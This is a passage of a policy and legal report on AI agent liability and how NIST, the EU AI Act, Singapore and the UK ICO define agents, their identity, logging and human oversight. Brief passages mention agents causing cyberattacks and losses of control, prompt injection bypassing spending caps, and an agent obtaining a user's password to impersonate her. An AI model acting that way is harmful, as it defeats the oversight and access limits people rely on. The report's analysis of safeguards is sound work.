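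The reply about every major lab could help OpenAI by suggesting that it did no worse than its competitors, but it could also hurt the company, because a problem known across the industry is easier to foresee. Four non-profit organisations focus on the industry-wide problem in a separate suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) refers to reports that companies were investigating dozens, and eventually thousands, of cyberattacks and similar losses of control. Those reports came after the Hugging Face attack, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. They would be much stronger evidence against a company whose agents cause harm next year.

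California is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance law, not for negligence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants court-ordered changes, the return of money people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The court could therefore decide the case without saying what a victim must prove to get damages. It is also unclear how section 1714.46 would apply, because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the plaintiff here is the state's people as a whole.

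Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on counts that include two of negligence and two of breaking product liability laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The suit concerns what ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, such as encouraging vulnerable people towards suicide, rather than agents that break into computers. But the court may rule earlier on the questions Clara would face, including whether a company that offers a language model over the internet has supplied a product.

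## How do regulators and public bodies define agents?

Regulators can impose duties before something goes wrong, while courts usually consider an AI agent's status afterwards. A company's duties may depend on how the rules describe its software. Public bodies in the United States, the European Union, Singapore and the United Kingdom all describe AI agents as systems and leave responsibility with people and organisations. They differ over which systems count as agents and what those responsible must do.

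### NIST's concept paper

In a concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth and colleagues define software and AI agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision" to achieve complex goals. The center builds example security systems from commercially available products. It took comments on the paper, which is not binding, from 5 February to 2 April 2026 to help plan a project on agent identity.

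The project covers less than this definition suggests. Booth and colleagues exclude language models that work without other resources, and retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents and a model answers from them. They limit the first project to agents inside a company, because the company can see and control more of what those agents do. They would leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

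The paper doesn't choose among the three technical classes, and the standards it lists could support any of the three. SPIFFE could identify an agent as a workload, OAuth could handle delegation, and SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across systems, could manage something like a directory entry for the agent. Kasselman and colleagues, by contrast, class agents as workloads from the start.

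Much of the paper consists of questions for reviewers. Several apply directly to Alice's $48,000 order:

| Topic | Question in the paper | What it means for Alice's company |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Should an agent's identity depend on particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries? | Whether the agent keeps its identity when it moves to new servers |
| Delegation | How should systems handle authority that an agent uses on someone's behalf? | Whether the ordering system applies Alice's limit or the agent's |
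| Human approval | How can a company link an agent's identity to a person's? | Whether an approval counts only for this agent and this person |
| Audit | How can agents log their actions and intent so that others can verify the log? | Whether an auditor can trust the agent's account of the order |
| Prompt injection | What limits the damage after an attack succeeds? | Whether a spending cap still holds after the agent reads the email |

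Booth and colleagues also ask how a system would determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. Alice might have permission to see parts orders and delivery dates, but together they could reveal a product the company hasn't announced, so checking her permission for each source separately wouldn't be enough.

One of the audit questions is how to link an agent's actions back to "human authorization", which is hard for an agent with no individual user, such as one that scans security logs overnight.

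### What NIST took from the responses

Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session. According to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. It now takes feedback continuously, without deadlines. The demonstration was still only a plan in November, so companies had no tested NIST design to copy.

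NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on the comments, takes a clearer position than the concept paper. It recommends treating agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all linked to the user or system operating the agent. An agent would then have its own identity and, where there is a user, also act under delegation from that user. Because the operator can be a system, the recommendation also allows for the overnight security-log agent.

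The post criticises the common practice of running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, which is a form of impersonation. NIST recommends restricting such agents, for example by running them in a sealed-off environment.

It also warns about elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools) that lets an agent ask the user for more information. An agent can usefully ask Alice which parts she needs, but one that obtained her password this way could impersonate her. The protocol also warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

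NIST considers consumer agents a harder case because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Work on credentials that link such an agent to its user is at an early stage.

The respondents disagreed about whether agents fit the existing classes. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from a company that builds digital identity software, treats agents much like workloads in containers. Aegis Labs (2026) argued that agents are a "third actor class", separate from people and service accounts, and need their own authorization model. Aegis Labs was promoting its own specifications for that model.

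NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate consultation on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that a large group of respondents, including the identity company Okta, wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials. They broadly agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several sell identity or security products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one might assume from the number of filings.

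PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to an official, Doug Cossa, the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity.

### Security controls for agents

NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay is a version of the catalogue for a particular kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supporting guidance.

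NIST proposed five security control overlays for AI in August 2025, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. More than a year later, neither agent overlay has reached a public draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* includes only one annotated outline, from January 2026, and it covers predictive AI.

The project changed its name on 20 October, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The NCCoE's web page now refers to "SI agents" but otherwise defines them almost exactly as the concept paper did, so the new name doesn't appear to change which software counts as an agent.

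An agent overlay would be useful because, until NIST publishes one, each organisation has to work out for itself how the existing catalogue applies to agents. Control IA-2 requires an organisation to identify its users and associate each user's identity with any process acting for them. Control IA-9 covers the identification of services and applications. Both seem to apply to Alice's purchasing agent, since it acts for her and is also an application that other systems must recognise. IA-9 is the control that mainly applies to the security-log agent.

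### The AI Act has no separate class for agents

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems". Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it* breaks the Act's definition into seven elements, including that the system is machine-based, has some degree of autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) help companies apply it. Software that only follows rules written by people is excluded, so a simple nightly reordering program isn't an AI system, even if it shares a service account with an agent that is one.

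The EU AI Act doesn't define "AI agent". In May 2026, the law firm ECIJA reported that the Commission had confirmed that it covers agents anyway, because they typically combine a general-purpose model with some form of interface (*European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, 2026, where "brokers" means agents).

The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. If Alice's company rents its purchasing agent, the vendor is normally the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company builds the agent for its own use, it can be both.

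An agent's autonomy matters more in the rules for the underlying model. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated as a model with systemic risk. If it is, its provider has to manage its risks, including those from its use in agents. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

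### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

Articles 12, 14 and 26 set out duties on logging, human oversight and use, but only for high-risk systems. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their intended use. Buying parts isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so the three articles would probably not apply to Alice's agent, however much it spent.

Recruitment is on the list. Suppose Alice's company also has an office in Dublin, where it rents an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and sends rejections. The duties would work like this:

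| Article | Who must act | What it requires for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the agent so that it automatically records events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14, human oversight | Provider, with measures for the deployer where appropriate | Make it possible for people to understand the agent's limits, override its output and stop it |
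| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require every log record to name the agent or the person who gave it the task. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. A company using an agent to search for job candidates could therefore have a compliant log that doesn't show which recruiter started a search.

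The log may also come entirely from the agent's own program, because the Act doesn't generally require the kind of independent second log that Dai and colleagues tested.

Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every rejection. The people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An agent that rejects a thousand candidates before anyone reviews its decisions would be hard to oversee effectively, even with a stop button.

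Under Article 26, the overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Naming a sponsor in Microsoft's directory wouldn't be enough if the sponsor didn't understand the agent's rankings or couldn't overrule them. The company would also have to tell candidates that it was using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as employment and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

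Agents are awkward to classify by intended purpose because they can take on new tasks without new software. Suppose the Dublin office has a general assistant for email and documents, and a manager asks it to shortlist job applicants. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The manager's request alone could therefore give the company those duties. The company can reduce this risk by blocking the assistant's access to job applications before anyone makes such a request.

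One transparency duty already applies to less risky agents. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, explains that since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidance on the duty names agents as an example. If Alice's purchasing agent emails a salesperson in the EU, the salesperson should be able to tell that software wrote the message.

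### Singapore and the UK

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework describes agentic AI as systems that can plan and act over several steps to achieve a goal. It deals with identity more directly than the AI Act does.

Under the framework, an agent should have its own identity, which the organisation links to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should record when the agent acts for a particular user, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. A delegated token would let the ordering system enforce that limit for Alice.

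Under the framework, organisations should also make people "meaningfully accountable", so giving an agent an identity doesn't transfer any responsibility to it. Organisations should divide responsibilities among the teams that build, secure and use the agent, and settle what they expect from outside vendors. They should also choose which actions a person must approve, such as payments or permanent deletions.

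The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, published a report on agentic AI in the same month. It describes these systems as generative AI with added tools and ways of interacting with the world, which let them take on more open-ended tasks. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their services.

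Data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A processor must be a person or an organisation, so software cannot be one, even though the role resembles that of a delegated actor. In the Dublin office's case, the recruitment vendor could be the processor. If the vendor also used the job applications to train models for its own purposes, it would probably be a controller for that use.

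The ICO warns that these roles may be hard to assign when several companies supply parts of an agent. It also warns against defining an agent's purposes too broadly. Data protection law requires a specific purpose and no more personal data than that purpose needs, so a company would struggle to justify giving an agent access to every mailbox in case it needs one.

### Do the definitions agree?

| Text | Words used | System, identity or actor? | Who carries the duties? | Binding? |
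|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, concept paper | Software and AI agents that decide and act with limited supervision | A system that needs an identity | None assigned; addressed to organisations that use agents | No |
| NIST, August post | "First-class entities" | An identity linked to a user or another system | None assigned; advice for organisations | No |
| NIST, control overlays | "SI agent systems", single or multiple | A system | The organisation securing it | No agent overlay yet |
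| EU AI Act | "AI system" | A system | Provider and deployer | Yes, with most high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Systems that plan and act over several steps | A system with its own identity | The organisation and the people it assigns | No |
| The ICO's report | Generative AI with tools for open-ended tasks | A system | Controller and processor | The report isn't, but data protection law is |

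The definitions agree that an AI agent can't carry legal duties itself. Even NIST's phrase "first-class entities" concerns credentials and permissions, not legal status. They agree much less about which software needs attention:

| Software | NIST's planned project | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model that ranks job applicants but uses no tools | Outside | High-risk |
| Alice's purchasing agent | Inside | An AI system, but probably not high-risk |
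| An agent that ranks applicants and sends rejections | Inside | High-risk |
| A consumer's shopping agent | Outside for now | An AI system, but the consumer has no deployer duties |

The difference comes from what each body is trying to prevent. NIST is mainly concerned with what software can access and do inside a company. The AI Act's strictest duties for AI systems depend on how the system could affect people's safety and rights, and even a model that can't send an email may lead to someone losing or being refused a job.

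A firm could follow NIST's advice closely and still breach the AI Act once the high-risk duties apply. For example, its recruitment agent could have a unique identifier, short-lived credentials and a token naming the recruiter, while nobody with enough training or authority oversaw its rankings of candidates.

Conversely, a firm that ran its recruitment agent under a shared service account might satisfy Articles 12, 14 and 26 if it kept the required event logs and appointed a capable overseer, since none of these articles expressly requires a separate account. The firm would still fall short of NIST's advice and Singapore's framework, and other security rules might require better access controls.

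Logging can also conflict with data protection law. Booth and colleagues want to track prompts and data sources so that companies can judge the risk of an agent's actions. If the recruitment agent's log keeps every application in full for years, it may help an investigator but hold more personal data than the firm can justify. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but it doesn't authorise keeping everything indefinitely.

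Telling a person that an agent is AI is also separate from identifying the agent to a computer. Alice's agent could tell a salesperson that it is AI and then log in to the supplier's website with her password, in which case the website would record only Alice.
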